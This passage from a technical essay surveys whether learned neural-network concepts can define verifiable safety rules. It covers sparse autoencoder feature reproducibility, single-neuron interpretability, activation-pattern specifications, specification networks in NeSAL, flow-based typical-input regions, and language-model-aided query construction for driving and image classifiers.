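z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)
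ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec
```

The list z is usually much longer than h, and σ sets most of its entries to zero. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible, often with a penalty for too many nonzero entries. Each entry of z is a feature, and the matching column of W_dec is its direction. If σ is a ReLU, a feature is active exactly when one weighted sum of h passes a threshold. So a sparse autoencoder amounts to thousands of linear readouts trained without labelled examples. People name the features afterwards by looking at the inputs that activate them.

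A sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features could provide the fixed stock of symbols that a formal language needs, if there were one correct dictionary to find. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether there is one in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random values from which training starts. They then matched each feature in one autoencoder to a partner in the other. A feature counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both gave the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

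On Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42 percent of their features. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of 131,000 features, they shared 30 percent. Among nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 percent of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Overlap was lower with larger dictionaries and higher with longer training. It was also higher with an older design that used a plain ReLU, which partly explains why earlier work had found more than 90 percent overlap.

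Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One autoencoder had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The closest match in the other run responded to single characters inside longer words. An engineer who needed the first concept would have found it in only one of the two runs.

Gerasimov and colleagues got more encouraging results when they trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group reappeared in almost none. These unstable features were active on 0.18 percent of words and word fragments, compared with 0.44 percent for stable ones, and tended to track spelling or punctuation. Removing them barely changed the language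 model's predictions.

The two studies are hard to compare because they used different models and defined a match differently. Gerasimov and colleagues counted a feature as matched if any feature in the other run had a similar decoder direction. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both kinds of score and calls Paulo and Belrose's the stricter. So the rise from 42 to 75 percent isn't evidence that autoencoders improved by that much.

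Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, span nearly the same lower-dimensional region of the activation space in every run, but the autoencoders divide that region differently. This finding helps someone who wants to know where a network stores information. It is less useful for someone who needs symbols, because a predicate depends on how the region is divided.

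More data may not settle the borders. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies how reproducibility depends on the amount of data, and its subtitle states that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. A proof doesn't strictly need reproducible features, though, because engineers can freeze one autoencoder along with the network and write their rules in its features, which will then stay the same. But they can't claim that these features are *the* concepts of the network, and the frozen autoencoder may lack a feature they need.

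### What happens when engineers retrain the network

All of these experiments retrained the autoencoder and left the network alone. Carmakers retrain the network too, whenever they collect new data, and then even the numbering of the neurons can change. The braking controller shows why. It computed h1 = max(0, v − d), h2 = max(0, d − v) and y = h1 − h2. Here is another controller:

```
h1 = max(0, d - v)
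h2 = max(0, 2v - 2d)
y  = 0.5*h2 - h1
```

The reordered and rescaled network gives the same y as the original for every speed and distance, so no test of the car's braking could distinguish them. But the condition h1 ≥ 0.5, which used to mean that the car was going fast near an obstacle, now means that it is going slowly with plenty of room. Applying the condition to h2 instead doesn't restore its original meaning, because h2 is now twice as large as the old h1 and reaches 0.5 much sooner. Paulo and Belrose note that any ReLU network of this kind can be reordered and rescaled in this way. Nothing in the training data favours one version over another.

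The practical remedy is to keep the labelled images and fit a new readout after each training run. This works reasonably well, but it changes the definition of `containsStopSign` each time. The old and new versions will disagree on some images, so the proofs for last year's network and this year's are of slightly different rules with the same name.

### The 2026 case for single neurons

Several groups now argue that researchers abandoned single neurons too soon. Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to write some of the papers that made superposition popular. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues that the evidence in those papers was misread. Retraining Inception v1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture made 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, preliminary checks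 suggest that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), found that setting the weakest 92 percent of neuron activations to zero in a related model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and a judge model used the descriptions to predict whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy against random text.

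Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output instead of what makes them fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John".

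Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with neurons as with autoencoder features. inneratom-ai (2026) is more sceptical in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Across 23 open models, larger models needed more neurons for each word or word fragment, though a smaller share of their total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

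If Cammarata is broadly right, a predicate for verification could be a threshold on one neuron, such as Z[0,5] ≥ 0.5, with a readable description attached. This would avoid the need to train an autoencoder, whose features might not exist in the network. Interference might also matter less, at least among the neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression to occur mainly in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer of a language model adds its results. A readout from the residual stream would still be subject to the interference shown in the example of the cancelling horse.

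Even clean neurons might not provide truth conditions. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. These ideas are related, and most people would call the neuron interpretable. But a predicate needs one threshold, and the choice of threshold determines whether the neuron means "the *Titanic*" or "travel by steamship". Cammarata mostly opposes standard thresholds across neurons. That seems right for understanding a network, but it leaves an engineer to choose each threshold by hand.

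The accuracy figures have the same limit. Random text seldom contains near misses, such as other shipwrecks, so 95 percent probably overstates accuracy on the cases that matter. Tigges and colleagues also report a neuron for Colorado with a rare second role involving tornadoes. Someone studying the model's typical behaviour can ignore that role, but a verifier could correctly return a tornado as a counterexample to a rule about Colorado.

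Labelled examples still seem to give better detectors than neuron descriptions do. In their post *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled text. Apart from the work on Inception v1, most of this evidence comes from language models with up to trillions of weights, which are far too large for any complete verifier.

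### Concepts that the network never needed

Rules also use concepts that the network did not need to learn. A network that only steers and brakes might treat a pedestrian and a cyclist identically, because the right response was the same in every training example. Its later layers may then have discarded the difference, in which case no readout from those layers can recover it. When researchers examined a driving network from Audi, there was one concept they wanted that they could not read out at all.

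Earlier layers contain more information because they are closer to the pixels, but they separate concepts less well. The input layer contains all the image's information about a stop sign, yet a weighted sum of its pixels is nearly useless as a detector. An engineer therefore needs a layer late enough to have separated the concept but early enough not to have discarded it, and such a layer may not exist.

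Some researchers hoped to get round this by listing everything a network represents. Paulo and Belrose quote the ambition to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", which might let people check, for example, that a model never lies. A full list now seems further away, or at least less urgent, because Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term programme of decomposing networks completely, towards work that can help safety immediately or within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The reasons given are mostly practical, such as the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models, so the change isn't an admission that the programme was impossible. But even a complete list would contain only the concepts that the network had learned, so we still couldn't write the rule about cyclists if "cyclist" weren't among them.

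### Do learned concepts combine like symbols?

Linear readouts can be combined with logical operators. "And" is the overlap of two half-spaces, "or" is their union, and "not" is the opposite side of the boundary. It is harder to tell whether the network's own representation is also built by combining concepts, so that "oval" is represented the same way in a horizontal row of ovals as in a ring of them.

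The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1998 that concepts must apply to things in the world, be parts of one another, and cause what a thinker does. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned some of these conditions into tests for image networks. They drew simple pictures with three properties, which were layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and stroke (clean or fuzzy). They gave each of the 18 combinations a nonsense name. A "dax", for example, is horizontal, oval and clean. They tested five networks, three of them pretrained on photographs, and used linear readouts to detect the properties and predict the names.

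Lovering and Pavlick tested grounding by changing one property of a picture and keeping everything else the same. The networks passed, giving the right name about 98 percent of the time. Lovering and Pavlick then made colour a misleading clue by giving each name its own colour in 99 percent of the training pictures. When the colours no longer matched the names, the pretrained networks still got about 75 percent right, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing.

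They also did fairly well on reuse. A readout that learned "horizontal", "vertical" and "ring" only from clean ovals recognised the same layouts in other shapes about 75 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Training it on more of the combinations improved its accuracy. This is good evidence of a shared representation, but a symbol whose meaning changes in a quarter of new contexts would be a poor basis for a proof.

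To test whether the properties were separable, Lovering and Pavlick deleted the direction that best distinguished the layouts. The accuracy of the layout readout then fell to about chance, while the shape and stroke readouts still mostly worked. So far, the results largely fit Fodor's theory.

The last test checked whether the networks had relied on the deleted property to name figures. If a network names a dax partly because it has detected a horizontal layout, then deleting the layout should leave it unable to tell a dax from a similar figure arranged in a ring. All five networks failed this test, because they still predicted names of figures with the right layout far more often than chance after the layout direction was deleted. Deleting more directions damaged every property at once.

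Lovering and Pavlick draw their conclusions cautiously because their tool deletes only information that a linear readout can use, and they mostly examined the final layer. A better tool might find the missing connection. They also looked for the connection across earlier layers, but the results were inconclusive. The simplest interpretation is that the representation contains layout more than once, and that the readout for names uses a different copy from the readout for layout.

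A verifier could exploit this when checking the rule "if the layout readout is horizontal, the network never outputs the name of a ring". On ordinary pictures the two copies agree, and the rule holds. But if the query ranges over all activations of the layer, the verifier can set one copy to "horizontal" and the other to "ring", which is a valid counterexample even if no picture could produce it. To exclude it, the engineer would have to describe which activations real pictures produce. This is the same problem as describing in-distribution inputs, but at a hidden layer.

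Lovering and Pavlick's figures cover only properties combined with "and", but many rules need more than that. "There is a head and there is a person" doesn't mean that the head belongs to the person. A readout of a whole layer can report that both are somewhere in the image, but that is also true when a pedestrian walks past a headless statue. Convolutional layers roughly preserve where things are, so engineers can apply a readout at each position, although Schwalbe and colleagues' detectors for body parts were often weak.

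Even adding concepts together, as in the triangle of sign, horse and umbrella, assumes that the network represents them linearly. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, describes this as a much deeper assumption than the idea that each concept has a single direction. According to the essay, most methods can adapt if some concepts need several directions, but researchers would have to start over if representations turn out not to be linear in this sense.

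### Activation patterns as specifications

Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, take the opposite approach. They give up on naming the parts and use the pattern of active and inactive neurons itself as the input condition. An activation pattern consists of two sets of neurons, A and D. An input follows the pattern if every neuron in A is on (its value before the ReLU is positive) and every neuron in D is off. All other neurons can be on or off. In the original braking controller, the pattern with h1 in A and h2 in D describes every situation in which v is greater than d.

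Geng and colleagues mine a pattern for each class by counting. To get the pattern for the handwritten digit 1, they run all the training images of a 1 through the network and record how often each neuron is on. With a parameter δ of 0.99, a neuron goes into A if it is on for at least 99 percent of the images, and into D if it is on for at most 1 percent. They then ask the verifier Marabou to prove

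```
for every x:  if x follows the pattern (A, D),  then N(x) = "1"
```

The pattern makes verification easier because it fixes the states of hundreds of ReLUs in advance. If a neuron is in A, Marabou can replace max(0, u) with u and add the condition u ≥ 0.

The test network has four layers of 256 neurons and reads images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The choice of δ matters a great deal:

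| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern (of 1,135) | Other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 0 |

At δ = 1.00 the pattern for 1 is too loose, because eight images of other digits follow it and some inputs follow the patterns of two digits at once. At δ = 0.99 Marabou proved that every input in the input space that follows the pattern for 1 gets the label 1. It also helped to prove that no input can follow the patterns of two digits. The pattern for 1 covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84 percent.

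Neighbourhoods of training images contain none of the test images, because two images of the same digit by different writers usually differ by much more than the ε for which a verifier can prove robustness. Geng and colleagues show a 1 and an altered copy that the network classifies as an 8. The altered copy is closer to the original than a genuine test image is to its nearest training image, so any neighbourhood large enough to reach the test image would also include the misclassified copy.

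This is a large improvement, but the 84 percent applies only to the digit 1, whose images are more alike than those of other digits. For each of the other digits, between 71 and 82 percent of test images follow their digit's pattern at the same δ. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, no pattern existed at δ = 1.00, and Geng and colleagues used patterns only to shrink neighbourhoods that had already failed verification. With ε at ten times its usual size and δ at 0.90, Marabou verified three of seven such cases, each against a single wrong label.

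Mined patterns also contain many neurons that the proof doesn't need. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, remove them one at a time. They drop a neuron from the pattern and run Marabou again. If the proof still succeeds, the neuron stays out, and if it fails or takes more than five minutes, they put it back. The result covers more inputs, because it demands less of them:

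| Digit | Neurons in the pattern, before | After | Test images covered, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 751 | 480 | 71.5% | 98.8% |
| 1 | 745 | 491 | 70.1% | 98.6% |
| 4 | 712 | 506 | 75.2% | 97.5% |

The starting figure for the digit 1 is 70 percent here and 84 percent in the earlier paper, although both use the same architecture and δ. The gain is substantial in either case, but it requires one run of the verifier for every neuron in the original pattern, or more than 700 runs for each digit. A faster version, which drops random groups of neurons, needed about 30 runs and covered roughly 93 percent.

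The method helps even where the inputs already have names. For one kind of head-on encounter in ACAS Xu, Geng and colleagues looked at the region where the correct advice is a weak left turn. Verified neighbourhoods of three sample points covered 4 percent of it, while a reduced pattern learned from the whole region covered 32 percent.

These proofs cover broad sets of realistic inputs, which very few other methods have achieved without a simulator. Geng and colleagues suggest that the pattern for 1 could be a candidate machine-checkable definition of the digit. But the pattern comes from the same network whose answer it is supposed to constrain, and it includes neurons close to the output. If an image of static matched the pattern, the network would provably label it 1 too. So the proof shows that the network is consistent over a large region, but the only evidence that the region contains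 nothing but ones is still the test set.

The mining procedure can use a label that isn't one of the network's outputs. For example, engineers could run photographs of pedestrians through a steering network and mine a pattern from its activations. The pattern would be a concept detector like any linear readout, but with on-off conditions instead of a weighted sum, and it would need the same evidence that it tracks pedestrians.

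Large networks are also hard to verify. Geng and colleagues used images that fool VGG-19, a large network for photographs, to guess which neurons matter in its last layers, and estimated patterns from those neurons. The patterns covered about 40 percent of the training images in a class and rejected every fooling image the researchers tried. No verifier could check the patterns, so they are useful for flagging suspect images but come without a formal guarantee.

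The patterns also have no terms for the features that make up a class. The reduced pattern for the digit 0 lists 480 neurons and their states, and Geng and colleagues leave the meaning of those neurons to future work. An engineer can use the pattern to prove that certain inputs get the label 0, but can't pick out the part that means "closed loop" and use it in a rule about the digit 8.

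## Can a second trained network stand in for the definition?

An engineer who can't write a definition of `containsStopSign` can train a network to detect stop signs and use its output instead. "If there is a stop sign, the car brakes" becomes "if the detector outputs yes, the car brakes". Both halves of this rule are conditions on numbers that a network computes, so a verifier can check it. A proof covers the images that the detector labels as containing a stop sign, which may not be the ones that people would label that way.

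Researchers have attached the detector to the driving network's last layers, placed it beside that network, or run it before the verifier starts. The choice affects how large the detector can be and which inputs a proof covers.

### A detector on the last layers

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019), Cheng, Huang and colleagues studied a driving network from Audi. The network takes a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and the direction the car should face. It backs up a conventional system that first identifies objects and lane markings. One rule was that the network should never suggest steering far to the left when the road bends to the right. The output condition is easy to write because the waypoint is only a few numbers, but "the road bends to the right" is as hard to define in pixels as a stop sign.

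Cheng and colleagues' method starts with images that a person has labelled by whether the road bends right. They train a second network to predict these labels, but its input is the activations of one of the driving network's last layers instead of the image. If `early` stands for the driving network up to that layer and `late` for the rest, the network breaks the rule when

```
there is an image x with
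    bend(early(x)) = yes   and   late(early(x)) = far left
```

To check this directly, a verifier would have to analyse the whole network, which can have millions of neurons. But the image affects the detector and the waypoint only through early(x). So Cheng and colleagues ask a simpler question, whether

```
there is a list of activations n with
    bend(n) = yes   and   late(n) = far left
```

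If no such n exists, no image can break the rule, because every image produces some n. The verifier can therefore ignore all the layers in `early` and still give a sound proof. Finding an n that satisfies both conditions doesn't prove that some image breaks the rule, because there may be no image that produces that n.

The search therefore needs a limit on n. Bound propagation from the pixels would give a sound limit, but Cheng and colleagues found it too loose. When they allowed every possible array of pixels, the verifier always found counterexamples that experts rejected as nothing like what a camera records, such as images without texture.

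They took the limits from the training data instead. They ran the training images through the network and recorded the smallest and largest values of each neuron in the chosen layer. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the verifier checked only values in that range.

These ranges form a box, which can still be too large. Suppose the layer has two neurons, and three training images give the activations (0, 0), (0.5, 0.6) and (1, 0.9). The box includes (1, 0), which isn't close to any of them. To exclude such points, Cheng and colleagues sometimes also recorded the range of the difference between neighbouring neurons. Here the second value minus the first ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, which rules out (1, 0), where the difference is −1. The two kinds of range together define a polyhedron, a region with flat sides, and a verifier can handle each side as one linear inequality.

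### Why the car has to check the proof's assumption

The proof applies only while the network's activations stay inside the polyhedron, and a new image may produce activations outside it. Cheng and colleagues' data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, with some variety in weather and lane, so an image of a mountain road could easily do this. The car can check as it drives, because it already computes the activations and only has to compare them with the stored limits. When a value falls outside them, this runtime monitor warns that the proof no longer applies. Engineers still have to decide what the car should do then, which is difficult if the network is itself the backup.

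A smaller polyhedron makes the proof easier but causes more warnings. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception*, a tutorial by Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), describes how engineers can widen each range by a small buffer, which makes the proof harder but causes fewer warnings. The tutorial also covers later work that sorts the training activations into clusters and draws a box around each, so that the empty space between clusters counts as unfamiliar.

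The monitor can't check whether the bend detector is right because, as the tutorial points out, a car on the road has no ground truth to compare its perception with. If the detector misses a bend but the activations look ordinary, the monitor gives no warning, even though the proof doesn't apply to that image. Cheng and colleagues deal with this by assuming that a detector with no errors on its training data has none on any other image. They acknowledge that this is an idealisation, and a later section discusses what a proof can still establish without it.

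### What the proof covered and what the network had discarded

With these limits, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network never suggests steering far left when the detector reports a right bend. This is a real result for an industrial network, but the rule is weak because a network that drove straight at every bend would also satisfy it. The right-turn rule that Parameshwaran and Wang checked has the same weakness, since a steering value of 0 satisfies it.

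Cheng and colleagues couldn't prove the more useful rule that the network never suggests going straight on a right bend. They suspect the main reason is a limitation of the driving network. This is plausible, but the proof may also have failed because the polyhedron contains activations that no road scene produces. We can't tell from the failed proof which explanation is right. A photograph of a right bend for which the network suggests going straight would show that the network breaks the rule.

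The detector Cheng and colleagues trained for traffic in adjacent lanes did even worse, scoring little better than chance. They suggest that the network had discarded the concept because the next waypoint doesn't depend on it, as information bottleneck theory predicts for layers near a small output. Training the same detector on earlier layers could test this explanation, since it should do much better there if the explanation is correct.

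If the explanation is correct, the failed detector is also evidence of a problem in the driving network. Consider the rule "never steer into the left lane while there is a car in it". If the last layers contain no information about that car, the waypoint can't depend on the car, so the network can obey the rule only by never steering into the left lane. Cheng and colleagues expect engineers could find a counterexample by collecting more data or making small changes to images.

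Moving the detector to an earlier layer might recover some of the lost concepts, but the verifier would then have to analyse more of the network.

### Specification networks

Xie and colleagues avoid losing concepts by giving the detector the image itself. This detector, which they call a specification network, can recognise a lorry alongside even if the driving network has discarded all information about it. But the verifier then has to analyse both networks in full, starting from the pixels.

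Rules about several networks need a language that can mention them all. Xie and colleagues' Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language (NeSAL) writes every rule in three parts:

```
{ condition on the inputs x1, ..., xk }
y1 ← h1(x1)  ∧  ...  ∧  yk ← hk(xk)
{ condition on the inputs and the outputs y1, ..., yk }
```

Each of h1 to hk is either the network under test or a specification network, and the arrow stores a network's output under a name. The form comes from Hoare logic, a standard notation for proofs about ordinary programs. If the inputs satisfy the first condition, then the inputs and outputs together must satisfy the last. For a driving network f and a stop-sign detector g, the rule is

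```
{ x1 = x2 }
y1 ← f(x1)  ∧  y2 ← g(x2)
{ y2 = yes  →  y1 = decelerate }
```

The first line gives both networks the same image. The middle line runs them, and the last line requires the car to slow down whenever the detector outputs yes.

Xie and colleagues check this with ordinary constraint solving. They put the constraints for both networks in one list, together with the first condition and the negation of the last, and the solver treats neurons from both networks the same way.

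A toy case shows how this works. Suppose an "image" is just two numbers between 0 and 1, the amount of red r and the amount of white w. The driving network brakes with strength f, and the specification network gives a stop-sign score g. The rule says that if g is at least 0.5, then f must be at least 0.3. The solver receives

```
0 ≤ r ≤ 1,   0 ≤ w ≤ 1
f = max(0, r - 0.2)
g = max(0, r + w - 1)
g ≥ 0.5
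f < 0.3
```

If g ≥ 0.5, then r + w is at least 1.5. Since w is at most 1, r must be at least 0.5, so f is at least 0.3. This contradicts the last line, so the list has no solution and the rule holds. If the engineer lowers the threshold on g to 0.4, the rule fails, because r = 0.4 and w = 1 give a score of 0.4 but a braking strength of only 0.2.

If the engineer instead raises the threshold to 1.2, the rule holds again, but only because g can never exceed 1. No image then counts as a stop sign, so no image can break the rule. Logicians call such a rule vacuously true, and a verifier reports it as proved like any other.

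In 2022 the standard version of the verifier Marabou couldn't take a query with more than one network. Xie and colleagues extended its input language and added code to track which variables belonged to which network. Other researchers merged several networks into one file before verification. Roy and colleagues object that the verified file is then not the one that runs in practice. Their VNN-LIB 2.0 makes merging unnecessary, because an engineer can declare the driving network and the detector separately and add an equation for each pixel to give them the same image. It can also express Cheng and colleagues' design, with equations linking the detector's inputs to a hidden layer.

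### Who supplies the specification network?

Xie and colleagues suggest three sources of specification networks. Engineers can train one themselves, preferably with a different architecture and different data from the network under test. Researchers and companies could share them in public repositories. Regulators, or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV, could supply official ones as a minimum standard for safety-critical systems.

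The different data matter because two networks that learned from the same photographs may make the same mistakes. If neither recognises snow-covered stop signs, the car can satisfy the rule and still drive past every one of them. An official network would give every manufacturer the same rule to satisfy, but it would also give them an incentive to train their cars to agree with that network even where it is wrong.

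How the supplier trains the detector also matters. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) gives the example of a concept detector that learns to treat stop signs and red lights as the same thing. This could easily happen if the supplier trained the detector only through its effect on whether a car stops. Separate labels for signs and lights would make the mistake much less likely.

### What happened in the experiments

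Xie and colleagues tested three properties on handwritten digits from MNIST and on the first ten classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). The first, a simpler version of the stop-sign rule, is that if the specification network detects a class, the network under test must give the image that label. The second is that the network under test is confident on any image that resembles the training data. Here the specification network is an autoencoder, and an image counts as resembling the training data if the autoencoder reconstructs it with little error. The third is that two separately trained classifiers give nearly the same outputs on every input.

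They trained five sets of networks and ran 2,200 verification tasks on a laptop, with a limit of 30 minutes each:

| Property | Images | Hidden neurons, network under test | Hidden neurons, specification network | Tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detected class gets its label | Digits, 28 × 28 | 30 | 30 | 50 | Counterexamples, one timeout |
| Detected class gets its label | Signs, 16 × 16 | 36 | 15 | 50 | All proved |
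| Confident on typical images | Digits, 14 × 14 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | Counterexamples |
| Confident on typical images | Signs, 16 × 16 | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | Counterexamples |
| Two classifiers agree | Digits, 28 × 28 | 60 | 60 | 50 | Counterexamples |
| Two classifiers agree | Signs, 16 × 16 | 105 | 105 | 50 | Counterexamples |

The tool nearly always returned a verdict within the limit, so the reduction to an ordinary verifier works, but these networks are tiny. The sign classifier in the second row has about 4,000 weights, and its signs are only 16 pixels wide, which makes them hard even for a person to read.

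The 50 proofs for traffic signs are probably vacuous. In the conference version of the paper, Xie and colleagues write that they believe the property held only because the specification network did not detect the class, which they attribute to the low resolution of the images. If they are right, the study contains no informative proof of a rule about a concept.

An engineer can guard against this fairly easily by using the verifier, before checking the rule, to search for any input on which the specification network outputs yes. If there is none, the rule is empty. The engineer should also run the specification network on labelled photographs of the class, since it might accept a patch of static and still reject every real sign.

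The many counterexamples are also hard to interpret. Xie and colleagues didn't train the networks to satisfy any of the properties, so failures were likely. The first and third properties also cover every possible array of pixels, and there is no reason to expect two separately trained networks to agree on all of them. A counterexample to the first shows only that the specification network and the classifier disagree about an image. Someone has to look at the image to decide which is wrong, and if it is noise, there is no sensible answer. The verdict is also the same whether a car fails on one strange image or at every stop sign. The survey *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NeSAL gives no quantitative measure of violations.

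### Restricting a proof to typical images

The autoencoder in the second property was meant to exclude noise, and the two counterexamples that Xie and colleagues show from searches with it look much more like digits than the ones found without it. An engineer could add the same condition to the stop-sign rule, so that the car has to brake only when the detector outputs yes and the autoencoder rebuilds the image well. But the largest acceptable rebuilding error is hard to choose, because an error of 0.1 doesn't correspond to any particular share of real images.

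*VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) replaces the autoencoder with a flow model, an invertible network F that matches every image x to exactly one list of numbers z with x = F(z). F is trained to turn a simple distribution over z into the distribution of the training images. In the paper's main design, the probability density of z falls as the sum of the absolute values of its entries rises.

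They also build F so that it stretches volumes by the same factor everywhere. The ranking of inputs by density then stays the same: if z is more typical than z′, the image F(z) is more typical than F(z′). So for any share q, such as 90 percent, there is a radius r(q) for which

```
the most typical share q of images
    =  { F(z) :  |z1| + |z2| + ... + |zd| ≤ r(q) }
```

A verifier can handle the right-hand side because it is a region with flat sides and F is piecewise linear. The engineer joins F to the network under test and proves the rule for every z in that region.

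Abu Zaid and colleagues tried this on the rule that a digit classifier should be confident when it labels an image 0 or 9. An ordinary verifier returned meaningless noise, while the search within the typical region returned counterexamples that they say lie within the data distribution. This is a clear improvement on the autoencoder's threshold, because an engineer can explain to a regulator what q means. But the "90 percent" depends on the flow model's estimate of the distribution, which could be wrong. A safety rule may also matter most in the other 10 percent. For example, a car must still stop at a stop sign half-covered by a fallen branch, even though such a sight is rare.

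### From a sentence to a query

In *Talking with Verifiers*, Elboher, Peleg and colleagues (2026) keep the detector out of the query. A user types a rule in English and supplies one input, such as a photograph. A language model and an object detector then turn the rule into an ordinary query about that input. One of their example rules is "the bird is classified correctly even if its beak is occluded".

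First, the language model reads the sentence and extracts an object, "bird beak", and an operation, "occlude". An object detector called Grounding DINO, which can search for things described in words, then draws a box around the beak in the photograph. The user sees the box and can reject it, in which case the program returns "unknown". If the user approves, the program writes a formula for this photograph x:

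```
for every x' in B(x, box):   N(x') = N(x)
```

Here N is the bird classifier, and B(x, box) is the set of images that masking the box can produce. Suppose the photograph is 100 by 100 pixels and the box is 20 by 12. If a masked pixel can take any colour, 720 of the 30,000 numbers can vary, and the other 29,280 stay fixed. This is local robustness with a different input region, so any standard verifier can check it.

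The formula doesn't capture everything in the sentence. It requires the masked image to get the same label as the original, even if that label is wrong. The classifier in the experiments has an accuracy of about 75 percent, so for roughly one photograph in four the proof would show that the bird is still misclassified when its beak is hidden. Engineers could fix this by comparing the output with a human label. The working version also limits the language model to nine operations, which include "remove" and "add noise" but not "occlude", so the model would have to pick the closest one.

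The box can be larger than the beak. If masked pixels can take any colour, a proof for a large box also covers every smaller box inside it, so including some sky around the beak makes the rule harder to prove but not wrong. A box around the bird's foot would be a mistake, because the proof would then be about hiding the foot.

### How often the pipeline finds the right part

Elboher and colleagues tested the pipeline on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and judged the results by hand. The language models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5 Mini, identified the object correctly 85 to 98 percent of the time and the operation 95 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model and the instructions. On a second task, with loan applications, the best score was 100 percent. Average parsing times ranged from about one to five seconds.

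Finding the object in the photograph was much harder. Elboher and colleagues tried full descriptions and bare object names, each with strict and loose settings for the detector. With loose settings, the detector was right 55 percent of the time for either kind of text. With strict settings, it was right 38 percent of the time with bare names and 23 percent with full descriptions. At least one of the four combinations was right in 83 percent of cases, but the program can't determine which one. A user could look at all four boxes and pick the best, so 83 percent is a fair estimate of the pipeline's accuracy with a user's help, compared with 55 percent without it.

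The approval step prevents most of these errors from turning into misleading proofs, since anyone can see whether a box contains a beak. But someone has to look at every photograph, and with the best single setting they would reject almost half of the boxes. Elboher and colleagues report how often the pipeline writes the right query, but not how many of the approved queries the verifier could prove. Their main worked example, about hiding the purple thorns in a picture, ended in a counterexample.

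The loan applications need no detector because the inputs already have names. For example, the requirement that the decision not change for applicants younger than 50 becomes a limit on the age input. The attribute was matched to the right input every time. But the working version is simpler than this example, since the language model returns only an attribute and a change such as "increase", so its output can't include the age limit of 50.

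Elboher and colleagues also describe a version for sound, which they did not implement. Its rule is that a network should still detect a siren when drilling noise gets louder. A detector would find the seconds of a recording that contain drilling, and the query would let the volume rise during those seconds.

They write that the framework doesn't sacrifice soundness or completeness. This is true of the last step, where the unchanged verifier answers the query as reliably as before. The guarantee doesn't extend to the English sentence, because its link to the query depends on a language model, a detector and the user's visual judgment.

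### All images or one image

The three designs give proofs with very different ranges:

| Design | Where the detector runs | What a proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | In the query, on a late layer | Every image that the detector accepts and whose activations lie within the training limits |
| Xie and colleagues | In the query, on the image | Every array of pixels that the detector accepts, or only the typical ones |
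| Elboher and colleagues | Before the query | One photograph, with one part of it changed |

Elboher and colleagues' proofs have by far the narrowest range. Proving the beak rule for all 11,788 photographs would take 11,788 queries, and none of the proofs would cover the next photograph. The format also can't express the stop-sign rule, because every query tests whether the answer for an existing image survives a change. This is a serious limitation for a car, which receives new images many times a second, but it matters less to someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on beaks.

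In return, the detector can be any size, because the verifier never analyses it. Elboher and colleagues can replace Grounding DINO with a better model when one appears. Xie and colleagues can't do this, because their specification network has to be small enough to verify, and a network with 15 hidden neurons is unlikely to recognise stop signs reliably. The verifier also searches the whole input region for violations, so it will find any odd pattern that the small network misclassifies as a stop sign.

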